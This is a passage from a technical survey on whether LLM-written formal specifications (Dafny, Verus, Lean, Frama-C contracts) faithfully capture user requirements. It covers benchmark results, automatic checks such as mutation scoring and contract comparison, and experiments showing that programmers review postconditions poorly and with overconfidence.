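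Models with higher acceptance rates also didn't reliably write better contracts. On the same tasks, DeepSeek-Reasoner's file acceptance rate was 24 percentage points higher than Llama 4's, yet its contracts were no closer to the references. A benchmark that ranks models by acceptance could therefore favour a model that writes looser contracts.

#### Specifications copied from faulty code

A contract inferred from code describes what the code does, so if the code is wrong, the contract may record the mistake and the proof will still succeed. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The team collected 1,403 C programs that people had written for 500 contest problems, 500 of them correct and 903 that gave wrong answers. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Pro each received the problem statement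 and a program, without being told whether it was correct, and wrote a specification. Frama-C, a verifier for C, then checked the program against it. A faithful specification should make verification fail whenever the program is wrong.

One of the correct programs shows why a model might follow the code. The problem builds a diamond out of cells, starting from one cell and adding all neighbouring cells at each step, and asks for the number of cells after $n$ stages. The first three answers are 1, 5 and 13. The program returns

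$$2n(n-1)+1$$

When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it wrote a postcondition with the same formula, and Frama-C proved it at once. When the model was also given the problem statement, it defined the diamond step by step, as the statement does. This definition is closer to the request, but verification failed because proving that it equals the formula takes induction, which Frama-C's solvers couldn't do. If the code had contained a plus sign instead of the minus, a postcondition copied from it would have verified just as easily.

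This pattern held across the correct programs. Frama-C verified 22.7% of them when the models saw only the code, 18.5% when they also saw the problem statement, and 9.3% when they saw only the statement and the function's signature. A pipeline that rewards verification therefore also favors specifications written from the code without regard to the request.

For the faulty programs, the three models wrote 185 specifications that passed verification but should have failed. The researchers ran each one on test cases and classified 111 as misled, meaning that the specification followed the program's wrong behaviour, and 74 as too weak to expose the bug. For GPT-5.5, 27 were misled and 6 were too weak. The classification relies on thresholds and agreed only moderately with human judgement, but people who sorted 150 specifications by hand also found more misled than weak ones (48 versus 27).

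GPT-5.5 wrongly passed only 33 of the 903 faulty programs, but it also failed to verify three quarters of the correct ones, so a failed verification was weak evidence of a bug. A successful verification was more informative. Only 36% of the programs in this collection were correct, compared with 79% of those GPT-5.5 verified. About one in five verified programs still had a bug, though that share would be lower in a collection with fewer faulty programs.

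The researchers could confirm a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the faulty programs. The true share for GPT-5.5 is probably higher, because 303 of its specifications were too complex for them to classify. Repeated repair helped overall, but GPT-5.5's results on faulty programs peaked after the first round and then fell. The model could not reliably tell whether a proof had failed because of a bad specification or a bad program, and some of its later edits may have brought the specification closer to the program's faulty behaviour.

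The models ran with extended reasoning switched off, which probably lowered their scores. Even so, GPT-5.5 did far better when it judged the programs in ordinary language. Using HoarePrompt, a method in which the model describes the program's state step by step, it recognised 87.5% of the correct programs in a subset of 557 and wrongly passed 6.4% of the faulty ones. Someone who only wants to know whether existing code has a bug may be better off asking the model for this kind of judgement than for a specification.

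### Newer models and the whole pipeline

None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 or Gemini 4, so the scores may understate what current models can do. The newest model with results for the whole pipeline is Claude Sonnet 5, which Qian and colleagues tested along with three others on 400 problems in C, Java, Rust and Python. Each model wrote a specification from a plain-language requirement and then, without changing the specification, had to write code that verified against it.

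Verification was only half of the score. For each problem, the researchers had written a list of the guarantees and preconditions that a specification should contain. A solver checked whether the model's specification implied each guarantee, and whether its preconditions allowed every input that they should. Claude Sonnet 5, with a single attempt per problem and no repair, did as follows:

| Language | Problems | Code verified | Code verified and specification covered every item |
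|---|---|---|---|
| C | 100 | 73 | 30 |
| Java | 100 | 90 | 65 |
| Rust | 100 | 96 | 68 |
| Python | 100 | 79 | 76 |

Across all four models, 71.0% of the programs verified and 44.1% also had a complete specification, so more than a third of the verified programs had an incomplete one. The gap is widest in C, perhaps because a C contract also has to cover which pointers are valid and which memory the function may change.

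Code repair did little to produce complete specifications. For DeepSeek V3.2 on the C problems, repair guided by the verifier's error messages raised the number of verified programs from 34 to 60, but the number that also had a complete specification rose only from 8 to 11. When the researchers supplied their own specifications, Claude Sonnet 5 with repair produced verified code for 91 of the C problems and all 300 of the others.

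Qian and colleagues also tried to improve the specifications by having each model list the individual requirements, translate them into a specification, and then check the result against the list. The average share of items covered rose from 72% to 78%, but the share of programs that verified fell from 71.0% to 65.6%, most likely because a fuller specification is harder to prove. The share of programs that succeeded on both measures rose slightly, to 45.6%, and adding repair brought it to 49.1%. Judged by verification rate alone, the more careful method would have looked worse.

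Claude Opus 5 passed all 30 problems in a small comparison in *AuXSpec* (2026), and Sonnet 5 passed 29. Each model wrote a Lean postcondition, an executable version of it, a program and checks, then fixed them using the compiler's error messages. Because the same model wrote all four pieces, a pass is much weaker evidence of faithfulness than the contest hacks in Agarwal and colleagues' benchmark.

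Specifications may also improve more slowly than proofs have, because no verifier can tell a model whether a specification matches a request. When Serbanuta and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 write proofs, it could run Lean an unlimited number of times to check whether each proof worked. For specifications, a model can get some feedback from examples of right and wrong answers, if the user or an existing test suite supplies them.

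## Automatic checks on the specification itself

Automatic checks can still show that a specification is wrong. A program can try the specification on examples, prove facts about it, or compare it with a second specification for the same task. Lahiri points out in the 2026 essay that only the user can settle whether a specification is right. Each check therefore relies on a substitute for the user, such as a set of tests or a working program, and misses whatever the substitute misses. The methods are also fairly young. Chechik, Kang and colleagues write in *Specification Engineering*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, that researchers understand little about how to validate specifications.

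### Running the specification on examples

A faithful specification must accept an example that pairs an input with the output the user wants. If a tester changes that output to a wrong one, the specification must reject the pair. The tester needs both checks because a contract with no postcondition accepts every output, so it would pass the first check.

Some postconditions can run as ordinary code, and a script can evaluate them on each pair. Many Dafny and Verus postconditions can't, since `forall x` may range over all the integers. In 2024 Lahiri proposed letting the verifier evaluate these instead. The tool replaces the method's body with one fixed input and one fixed output. Here is a simplified version for GPT-4's faulty contract for the shared elements of two arrays:

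```dafny
method Shared(a: array<int>, b: array<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures forall x :: x in r ==> (x in a[..] && x in b[..])
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] != r[j]
{
  assume {:axiom} a[..] == [3, 4, 5, 6];
  assume {:axiom} b[..] == [5, 7, 4, 10];
  r := [4];
}
```

If Dafny verifies this method, the contract accepts [4] as the result for these arrays, even though they share both 4 and 5. The `assume` lines would be unacceptable in a final proof, but here they only set up the test.

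The tool does this for up to five altered outputs per test and computes a mutation score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{altered outputs that the contract rejects}}{\text{altered outputs tried}}$$

The name comes from mutation testing, in which programmers plant small faults in a program to see whether its tests notice. Five altered outputs for the arrays above could give this result:

| Altered output | Contract with `==>` | Contract with `<==>` |
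|---|---|---|
| [4] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [5] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [6] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [3, 4, 5] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [4, 5, 7] | Rejects | Rejects |
| Score | 3/5 = 0.6 | 5/5 = 1 |

Lahiri's tool also gave the faulty contract 0.6.

When Dafny fails to verify one of these methods, either the contract rejects the output or the solver missed a valid proof. Lahiri computes the score only for contracts that Dafny has already proved to accept the right outputs. The proofs for a right and a wrong output differ in a single value, so a solver that found the first would probably find the second if it existed. This assumption seems reasonable, but any mistakes will raise the score, because the tool counts every failed proof on a wrong output as a rejection.

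The tool could handle 64 of the 153 contracts in the dataset. Nearly all of those that reviewers had labelled strong scored above 0.66, and the weak ones scored below it. Many of the other 89 failed because the script couldn't read the Dafny file properly, which is easy to fix. Other failures are harder to fix. If a contract uses a recursive function to count the true values in an array, Dafny has to unfold the function once per element. If a contract defines a non-prime as a number with a smaller divisor, Dafny has to find the divisor.

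Examples can also be wrong. Three contracts labelled strong failed because someone had miscopied the expected outputs, in one case giving 25 as the cube of 5.

#### Post2Exe

*VeriContest* uses a tool called Post2Exe to translate a Verus postcondition into a Rust program that can check thousands of outputs per problem. The benchmark therefore needs many wrong outputs, which it gets from a reference program that the contest site had already accepted. A language model writes five flawed variants of this program, each with a different kind of mistake, such as a missing edge case or a loop that stops one step early. The pipeline keeps only variants that pass some but not all of the ordinary tests. Another tool makes small mechanical changes, such as swapping one operator for another. Whenever a changed program and the original give different outputs for the same input, the changed program's output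 is used as a wrong one. To reach a target of ten wrong outputs for every right one, the pipeline then alters right outputs directly, for instance by adding 1 or reversing a list. A problem has about 246 right and 2,255 wrong outputs on average.

Post2Exe could translate 854 of the 1,006 postconditions, and it found that 60 of those 854 accepted a wrong output, although the benchmark's experts had already reviewed the specifications. One of the problems asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or [−1, −1] if the number is absent. The contract had one rule for entries equal to −1 and another for entries of 0 or more. If the number was in the list, the output [−9, −8] triggered neither rule, so the contract accepted it. The proof had succeeded because the reference program never returns such an output. Adding two clauses that require each entry to be −1 or at least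 0 fixed this.

Claude Opus 4.7 left a much larger gap in its specification for the same problem. It wrote a correct program but proved only that the result has two entries. Verus accepted the proof and the program passed every test, but the postcondition failed to reject wrong answers when the researchers ran it on them.

The experts reviewed the other 152 postconditions by hand and found 13 more that were too weak. Two reviewers disagreed at first on 21 of the 152. Post2Exe failed to translate 5% of the easy LeetCode problems and 18% of the hard ones, so reviewers have to check a larger share of the hard problems by hand, where a mistake is easiest to miss. Translation also doesn't guarantee a usable test. Serbanuta and colleagues rewrote the benchmark's specifications in a form that can run, but found that the test suites for 169 problems still couldn't finish.

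An altered output can still be correct. For example, reversing [4, 5] gives another correct answer to the shared-elements task, and a faithful contract accepts it. For two problems with several correct answers, Serbanuta and colleagues had to check every answer their specification accepted against the original specification, and all were valid. This is partly why Lahiri reports a fraction instead of a pass or fail. A score below 1 is a reason to inspect the altered outputs that the specification accepted.

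#### What the examples miss

To measure the blind spots, Wang and colleagues took contracts that Verus had proved equivalent to a reference and changed each in one known direction. They then ran the examples on the 943 changed contracts:

| Change to the contract | Contracts | Detected by the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter precondition | 394 | 391 |
| Looser precondition | 62 | 46 |
| Looser postcondition | 415 | 334 |
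| Stricter postcondition | 72 | 0 |

The zero follows from how the researchers built the test. They got the correct outputs by running the reference program, and they kept a changed contract only if that program still satisfied it. A contract that needlessly requires ascending order therefore passes every example if the program happens to sort its results. Adding a second correct output for the same input, such as [5, 4] beside [4, 5], would expose the unneeded requirement, but someone has to know that both outputs are correct.

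The undetected looser preconditions are easier to prevent. In one task, deleting the requirement that `N` be positive allowed inputs where `N` is 0. Every invalid input in the suite also broke another rule, so the looser contract still rejected all of them. Wang and colleagues recommend writing invalid inputs that each break a different rule.

Passing all the examples is modest evidence that a contract is correct. Of 4,749 AI-written contracts that Verus accepted and that passed every available example, Verus proved 63% equivalent to the reference. Some of the rest are probably equivalent too, since a proof can fail even when the contracts are equivalent.

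### Planting faults in the code

Another test, which needs no expected outputs, checks whether a contract excludes faulty code. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) introduces a small fault into a verified Dafny program and runs the verifier again. If the program still verifies, the contract may be too weak to exclude the fault. For example, Dafny still verifies the shared-elements program without the `if` block that adds elements to the result.

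The tool can make 40 kinds of change to a program, some taken from similar tools for other languages and others from a study of 1,475 bug fixes in public Dafny projects. The researchers ran it on 794 programs and examined 284 of the faults it introduced that still passed verification. They found five weak specifications this way.

Most survivors are harmless because the changed program does the same thing as the original. In `Largest`, for instance, replacing `a[i] > m` with `a[i] >= m` only makes the program overwrite `m` with an equal value. No general method can detect all such cases, so a person has to sort through the survivors.

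Loop invariants can also hide a weak contract. Suppose the contract of `Largest` had only the upper-bound condition, but the loop kept the invariant that `m` is one of the elements examined. If the tool changed `m := a[i]` to `m := a[i] + 1`, the output would still satisfy the contract. Dafny would reject the program because the invariant fails, so the contract would seem to have caught the fault. Amaral and colleagues count invariants as part of the specification, so this isn't an error by their definition, but it would mislead a reader who relies only on the contract.

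An earlier tool, IronSpec, makes the contract stricter instead of changing the code. If the program still verifies, the original contract guarantees less than the program does. According to Amaral and colleagues, this exposed two faults in 14 Dafny methods. The user may not want the extra guarantee, such as a particular order. If the program is wrong, adopting the stricter contract may write its mistake into the specification.

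### Proving facts about the specification

Some errors show up in a proof about the contract alone, before any code exists. The simplest fact to prove is that at least one input meets the precondition:

$$\exists x.\; P(x)$$

One concrete input that satisfies a precondition is enough to show that the precondition is not always false. Wang and colleagues ran the opposite test, asking Verus to prove that a precondition is always false or a postcondition always true. Verus proved one or the other for 104 of the 7,081 accepted contracts. The test is easy to run and needs neither examples nor a reference, but it finds only contracts that place no constraint on the code. For example, the postcondition "the result is at least zero" passes because a negative result would violate it.

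It is also worth proving that every valid input has some acceptable output:

$$\forall x.\; P(x) \Rightarrow \exists y.\; Q(x, y)$$

The AI-written contracts for the Codeforces rectangle problem fail this check because they leave out the guarantee that a suitable point exists. Once someone has verified a program against the contract, the check is redundant, because the program's output serves as $y$.

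#### Uniqueness

If a task has exactly one right answer for each input, the contract should allow only one:

$$\forall x, y, z.\; P(x) \wedge Q(x, y) \wedge Q(x, z) \Rightarrow y = z$$

The Dafny lemma about the maximum of a list is a proof of this kind, and it would fail without the membership condition.

A quicker alternative is to search for a second output that the contract accepts. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) describes LeetProof, a Lean system that does this for each test case. It first tests whether the precondition accepts the input and the postcondition accepts the expected output. Then it tries other outputs, and if the contract accepts one, it sends that output to the model as a counterexample. Finding none does not prove that none exists, because the search, unlike the lemma, does not cover every input and output.

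The postcondition `m == 0` allows exactly one output for every array but is still wrong. The uniqueness check also raises false alarms when several answers are acceptable, though a weaker version may still work. In the shared-elements example, one could prove that any two accepted results contain the same elements, in any order. The contract with `==>` fails this weaker check because it accepts both [4] and [5], while the contract with `<==>` passes.

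#### Examples as consequences of the contract

Dafny checks a method call using only the method's contract, so an ordinary call can test the contract:

```dafny
method Check() {
  var a := new int[] [5, 3, 7];
  var m := Largest(a);
  assert m == 7;
}
```

To verify this, Dafny has to prove that the array meets the precondition and that the postcondition forces the answer to be 7, which may take a few extra assertions as hints. A successful proof is more informative than a mutation score for the same input because it rules out every wrong output instead of five. If the contract had only the upper-bound condition, the assertion would fail.

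A contradictory postcondition would pass, though, because anything follows from a contradiction, so Dafny would even verify `assert m == 8`. The tester therefore also needs either the earlier check that the contract accepts 7 or a verified body for `Largest`.

Such checks can take more text than the specification. Chechik and colleagues include Princeton researcher Pamela Zave's account of a formal model of how computer networks fit together. She reports that 62% of the model's code exists only to validate it.

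### Comparing code, documentation and contract

An early attempt to automate the whole comparison came from Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Clover*. Their system takes a program, its contract and a plain-language description. GPT-4 tries to rebuild one of the three from another, and the system compares the result with the original. The comparisons run in both directions between each pair, which makes six checks:

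| Given | GPT-4 rebuilds | Method of comparison | Correct programs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and contract | Nothing | Dafny verifies the code | 60 of 60 |
| Contract | Code | Same outputs on five inputs | 53 of 60 |
| Description | Contract | Dafny proves the contracts equivalent | 51 of 60 |
| Contract | Description | GPT-4 compares the meaning | 60 of 60 |
| Code | Description | GPT-4 compares the meaning | 58 of 60 |
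| Description | Code | Same outputs on five inputs | 49 of 60 |

Clover accepts a program only if it passes all six checks. On 60 textbook-level Dafny programs, it accepted 45 of the correct versions, or 52 when each check was allowed ten attempts. Most of the wrong rejections happened because GPT-4 wrote invalid Dafny, which newer models do much less often. The researchers also made four faulty versions of each program, and Clover rejected all 240, although Dafny had verified every one.

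The most useful check was rebuilding the contract from the description, because Dafny compares the two contracts exactly. This check rejected all 60 versions in which only the contract was too weak. When the researchers weakened the description to match, it rejected 44, and the other checks caught the rest.

On 33 programs from an outside dataset, Clover accepted 24, all of them correct. Of the nine it rejected, six had real faults, including a postcondition that was too weak.

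The experiment left out programs whose code, contract and description had all changed in the same way, because these would be correct programs for another task. This is reasonable for a test of consistency, but a model that misreads a request and writes all three artifacts produces the same kind of program. Clover therefore has to start from a description that a person wrote or checked.

#### Translating the contract back

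A plain-language version of a contract is also useful by itself, because someone can compare it with the original request. In Clover, GPT-4 made this comparison, but Sun and colleagues report that it often overlooked missing or added information unless the two descriptions directly contradicted each other.

This matters because weak contracts are usually missing a requirement. A careful translation of the faulty shared-elements contract would be "every element of the result is in both arrays, and none repeats", and a lenient judge may not notice that this allows the result to leave out shared elements. The model that translates the contract shouldn't see the request either, since Amster and colleagues found that a model that has seen the request tends to read the request's requirements into the contract.

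### Comparing independent specifications

Several models can also write contracts for the same request, and a verifier can try to prove that each contract implies the others. If two contracts aren't equivalent, an input and output that satisfy only one of them show the difference. For instance, this would separate the two readings of "remove duplicates". The comparison can reveal an ambiguity that nobody had noticed, but not which reading the user meant.

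Wang and colleagues used agreement between models to audit their reference contracts. They flagged a reference for review if the task had at least six accepted contracts and at least 80% of them, from three or more models, appeared to guarantee more than the reference did. This was one of five signals they used to select the 61 references they reviewed. They repaired the reference for the minimum of an array by adding a requirement that all 11 AI-written contracts included. Verus proved 10 of the 11 equivalent to the repaired reference, and the other differed only for empty arrays, which the precondition excludes.

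A tool has to find a concrete example on which two specifications differ before it asks a user to choose between them, because failing to prove them equivalent doesn't show that they differ.

Agreement between contracts is weaker evidence than it looks when similar models wrote them. GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro both left the same guarantee out of their contracts for the rectangle problem, so comparing the two wouldn't have exposed the error. Contracts written by people, or from different descriptions of the task, would probably be more independent, but they take more work to produce.

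### When the model under review writes the tests

Models often write the examples too. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026) describes a system that gives a model the task, a list of requirements and some correct outputs, then prompts it to write incorrect outputs and note which requirement each one violates.

Suppose a model takes "remove duplicates" to mean "keep one copy of each number". If it also supplies the expected outputs, it will list [1, 2, 3, 4] as right and may list [1, 3, 4] as wrong. Its own contract then gets a perfect score, while a faithful contract fails. When a check fails in LeetProof, the system has the model revise the contract, even though the test may be wrong instead. A bad test could therefore turn a faithful contract into an unfaithful one.

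Tests like these still catch translation errors, such as `==>` in place of `<==>`, because their expected outputs are correct even when the specification is not. To catch a misreading of the request, the expected outputs must come from another source. Here, one example from the user, showing [1, 3, 4] for [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], would be enough.

A model can safely invent test inputs if the correct outputs come from another source. In *VeriContest*, models write programs that generate inputs, and Verus proves that every generated input meets the precondition, which experts have checked. The correct outputs come from code that the contest site accepted. Most software has no such site, although an older version of the program can sometimes supply the outputs.

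### Errors that remain

The methods fail in different places, so it makes sense to combine them:

| Error in the contract | Examples from a trusted source | Faults planted in the code | Proofs about the contract | Independent contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | Caught if a wrong output exposes it | Caught if a fault exploits it | Caught if the answer should be unique | Caught if another author included it |
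| Impossible precondition | Caught | Caught, since every fault survives | Caught | Caught |
| Unwanted extra condition that the program happens to meet | Missed if that program produced all the examples | Missed | Missed | Caught if another author left it out |
| Misread request | Caught if an example shows the difference | Missed | Missed | Caught if another author read it differently |

None of these checks can find a requirement that nobody stated and no test exercises. Vempaty and colleagues list this as the blind spot of checks like Post2Exe. Suppose a shop asks for a list of its customers in order of customer number. The list must leave out customers who have closed their accounts, but nobody says so and no example includes such a customer. The contract requires the list to contain every customer in the database exactly once, in ascending order. It passes the checks because some input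 meets the precondition, each database has exactly one acceptable list, code with planted faults fails verification, five models write the same contract, and its plain-language translation matches the request. Someone who knows about the closed accounts could still notice the error in the words "every customer in the database".

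## Whether people review specifications better than code

No automatic check can find the missing rule about closed accounts, so a person has to notice it while reading the contract. The case for verified AI code assumes that people can do this, and do it better than they find bugs in code. Researchers have interviewed programmers who use verifiers at work and run several experiments on how well people judge formal statements. None of those experiments gave one group the contract and another group the code of the same program, so any comparison is indirect.

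### How Dafny users review

Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Formal Verification on Software Development*, interviewed 14 experienced Dafny users. All had worked on projects of more than 500 lines, and half on projects of at least 10,000. Ten said they used code review to look for errors. They read the specification most closely and mostly skip the proofs, since Dafny has already checked them. One participant reads only what Dafny takes on trust, such as the contracts of outside libraries.

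Dafny won't flag a wrong contract, so review and testing are among the few chances to catch the mistake. One participant described review as the only time to check whether the preconditions and postconditions are strong enough. Another ran verified code beside the old version on real data for months and found seven or eight differences, although the team had already fuzzed the verified code extensively.

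One participant gave an example of a flaw that a reviewer can learn to spot. This is its contract, slightly shortened:

```dafny
method ApplyDiscount(x: real, percent: real) returns (res: real)
  requires 0.0 <= x
  requires 0.0 <= percent <= 100.0
  ensures 0.0 <= res
```

The method computes a percentage of `x`. The contract requires the percentage to be at most 100, but the postcondition requires only a nonnegative result, which any nonnegative inputs would give. Whoever wrote the limit probably expected the result to be at most `x` and forgot to put this in the postcondition. For 25% of 80, the code returns 20, but the contract would also allow 1,000. Requiring the result to be at most `x` would still allow anything from 0 to 80. Only an exact formula, `res == x * percent / 100.0`, allows just 20.

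The participant advises making the postcondition as tight as possible, then making the precondition as loose as possible. If a precondition turns out to be unnecessary, the postcondition is probably too weak. A tool could do part of this by deleting each precondition in turn and rerunning the verifier.

Verification also gives reviewers more to read. A single change may update the specification, the code with its proof, and the translated version in Java or Go that actually runs. One participant complained of "three times more things to check". Proof hints inside the methods make them longer. Three participants regularly read the translated code because they didn't fully trust the translation. Reviewers still have to judge whether the code is fast enough and whether colleagues will be able to maintain it.

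Some teams have written scripts that produce separate reviews for the specification and the translated code, and Mugnier and colleagues recommend tools that let a reviewer hide everything except one part. Such a view would especially help with AI-written programs, where the proof may be many times longer than the code.

Interviews can show where reviewers look but not how many errors they miss. For that, researchers have to give people specifications with known faults.

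### How often people notice a wrong specification

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to contract review. Each of 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals, judged ten postconditions that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written for short functions. They saw each function's description and code, could assume the code was right, and decided whether the postcondition described the function correctly. A postcondition counted as incorrect if it was too strong, meaning that it rejected at least one correct output.

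Participants recognised 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the rate expected from guessing. They rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. On average, they spent 123 seconds when they caught an incorrect postcondition and 97 seconds when they missed one.

These figures make review look like a weak filter. Suppose that 75% of the contracts a model writes are correct, and that reviewers perform as they did here, approving 74% of the correct contracts and 51% of the incorrect ones. The share of approved contracts that are correct is then

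$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.74}{0.75 \times 0.74 + 0.25 \times 0.51} \approx 0.81$$

The review has raised the share from 75% to 81%. Of the contracts that reviewers reject, 61% would in fact be correct.

The task with the biggest gap was the one about the shared elements of two lists. Its incorrect postcondition was:

```python
ret == sorted([value for value in l1
               if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
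```

For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right answer is [1]. The expression on the right goes through the first list and keeps both copies of 1, which gives [1, 1], so the postcondition rejects the right answer. Only 10% of the participants who saw it noticed. By contrast, 92% approved the correct postcondition:

```python
all(i in l1 and i in l2 for i in ret) and ret == sorted(set(ret))
```

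The study counts this specification as correct because every right answer satisfies it. But it also accepts the empty list, a gap it shares with the Dafny contract that expert reviewers had labelled strong.

For AI-written code, a postcondition that is too weak is more dangerous than one that is too strong, since a failed proof would probably expose the one that is too strong. Kaufman and colleagues asked participants how completely each postcondition captured the function's behaviour, though they didn't count weakness as an error. For the correct postconditions, these ratings had a correlation of only 0.18 with the share of planted bugs each could detect.

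#### Specifications that allow a bad outcome

An earlier experiment, reported in *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), tested whether people notice that a specification is too weak. It used signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on how a system behaves over time, such as "the robot reaches the flag within ten steps and is never next to an opponent". The 62 participants saw a map for a game of capture the flag and a specification for one team's plans. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some such plan could lose, or no plan could meet it.

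Participants scored 45% on average, and guessing would have given 33%. They were right more often than wrong when the specification guaranteed a win, but wrong more often than right when it allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped looking once they found one winning plan that fitted the rules. A reader also has to look for losing plans, because a specification that allows a winning plan may allow losing ones too.

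In a follow-up study, also titled *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to make people do that search. They tested 55 people on a similar game with only two possible answers. People in two of the three groups had to draw three winning paths that obeyed a specification before calling it valid, or one losing path that obeyed it before calling it invalid. One of these groups also had a program that checked whether each path obeyed the specification. The third group answered without having to draw any paths.

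| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answered without drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths, no checking | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths, with checking | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, although drawing took about twice as long. In the group without checking, a third of the paths broke the specification. People who wrongly approved an invalid specification were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it. They understood the rules well enough to find winning examples, and those examples reinforced their mistaken belief that the specification was valid.

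This study found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid specifications, so the tendency to approve may depend on how researchers set up the task. One participant approached the task by imagining that the robot wanted to get caught. The same approach suits contracts for AI-written code, where the reader can look for the laziest or most harmful program the contract would accept.

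### Logic over time and Dafny contracts

Signal temporal logic is harder to read than most Dafny contracts, so the scores above probably don't carry over directly. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence on where readers of such logics go wrong. It studies linear temporal logic, a simpler relative that engineers use to specify systems that keep running, such as controllers. The team began the study after two of them attended a research talk in which the speaker explained the logic wrongly and nobody in the audience noticed.

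The participants were 57 students who had taken lectures on the logic, 29 researchers who had used it before, and then another 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. The questions were about very small systems, such as a panel with a red, a green and a blue light.

| Group | Errors when turning a formula into English | Errors when turning English into a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
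| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

People made about half as many errors reading formulas as writing them. This favours having a model write the specification and a person read it. However, these readers only had to translate formulas into English, while a reviewer also has to decide whether the formula matches what the user wanted. Their 15% error rate is also high for researchers reading short formulas about three lights.

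In this logic, a formula without the word "always" applies only to the first moment, but many people read formulas like "if Red is on, then Red is on three steps later" as rules for every moment. "Red until Green" requires Green to come on eventually, but half of the 57 students thought that Red could stay on forever.

A Dafny contract relates one input to one result and usually doesn't mention time, so a reader can't make these exact mistakes. But the operators translate into the quantifiers that Dafny uses, with moments in place of array positions:

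$$\text{always } p:\;\; \forall t.\; p(t) \qquad\quad \text{eventually } p:\;\; \exists t.\; p(t)$$

$$p \text{ until } q:\;\; \exists t.\; \big(q(t) \wedge \forall s < t.\; p(s)\big)$$

The formula for "until" has the same structure as a contract for finding the leftmost position of a number in a list, which requires that the number is at some position and that no earlier position contains it. Both require the reader to track one quantifier inside another. Dafny contracts include an explicit range for every variable, as in `forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length`, whereas temporal logic leaves the moments implicit, so a Dafny reader is less likely to misjudge which values a condition covers. Some contracts do need reasoning over time, such as a rule about every state that a blockchain program can reach.

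Older studies looked at Z, a specification language that describes what must be true before and after each operation and is closer to Dafny. According to Siu and colleagues, students in a course on formal specification correctly interpreted the symbols 89% of the time, logical implications 79% and incomplete operations 63%. Other studies found that computer scientists trained in Z often reasoned about formulas as if the formulas were everyday sentences, especially when they mentioned familiar real-world things.

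#### Training and confidence

It isn't clear that training fixes the problem. In the capture-the-flag study, the 13 participants who were familiar with formal methods tended to score somewhat higher than the others, but they were very confident, and just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Hurley and colleagues found no significant effect of such familiarity. Among the Python programmers, neither programming experience nor experience writing assertions predicted who would judge well. In the Z studies, years of practice predicted accuracy better than the kind of training did.

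The most encouraging result comes from *AuXSpec*, in which a researcher with Lean experience reviewed 300 reference problems. The reviewer found errors in 12 of the specifications and missed errors in two others, which surfaced only when someone tried to prove theorems about them. Nine of the 12 would have gone unnoticed without the review. The true detection rate is lower than 12 in 14 if both the reviewer and the proofs missed some errors. This reviewer was an expert looking for mistakes, whereas the Python programmers were answering a survey for a $12 gift card. The experiments may therefore underestimate what a careful reviewer can do, but most people who ask an AI system for a program are not Lean experts.

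### Explanations in plain language

One remedy is to have a model explain the contract in English. Kaufman and colleagues preregistered the prediction that this would work. They gave participants either no comment or one that matched the postcondition exactly, added a condition, left one out, or added one and left out another.

Even exact comments didn't significantly improve accuracy. When the comment left out a condition, participants were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% when there was no comment. That difference could be chance, but participants did significantly worse with incomplete comments than with exact ones. They also felt more confident with an incomplete comment than with none (4.25 out of 5 against 3.99). They seem to have treated the comment as evidence that they had understood the postcondition.

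Siu and colleagues got a similar result with temporal logic. They showed participants the same specifications as formulas, as indented English text and as decision trees. Participants liked the English version best, but the format made no significant difference to their scores. The hard part is apparently working out what a set of conditions allows, which readers still have to do when the conditions are in English.

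Researchers have rarely tested the claim that formal specifications are easy to read. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim about temporal logic, and none had tested it on people outside the research team.

To find out how programmers reach their judgements, Kaufman and colleagues asked ten more people to think aloud while judging five postconditions each. Postconditions were easy to judge when participants could compare them with the description clause by clause. For a function that should accept only integers, one participant saw at once that the postcondition didn't mention integers. In 12 of the 50 judgements, participants relied on a feeling that the postcondition looked right or wrong. These judgements accounted for 7 of the 11 mistakes.

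In the larger experiment, people did better on postconditions that contained a type check or an equation between numbers, and seemed to do worse on those with an implication or a condition on every element of a list. These results are exploratory and the last two are borderline, but those two are a bad sign for contract review because Dafny contracts consist largely of implications (`==>`) and `forall` conditions.

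Comparing clauses works only if the description contains the requirement. It can't help a reader check the customer list, because the request never mentioned closed accounts. That reader has to think about the customers themselves, which is easier with a concrete list.

### Approving examples instead of reading formulas

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tested TiCoder, a system in which a language model writes several candidate programs and several tests. TiCoder shows the user one test at a time and asks whether the program should behave that way. It then discards the candidates that are inconsistent with the answer.

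TiCoder picks the test that tells it the most about the candidates. If $G^+$ is the set of candidates that pass a test and $G^-$ the set that fail it, the score of the test is

$$\frac{\min(|G^+|, |G^-|)}{\max(|G^+|, |G^-|)}$$

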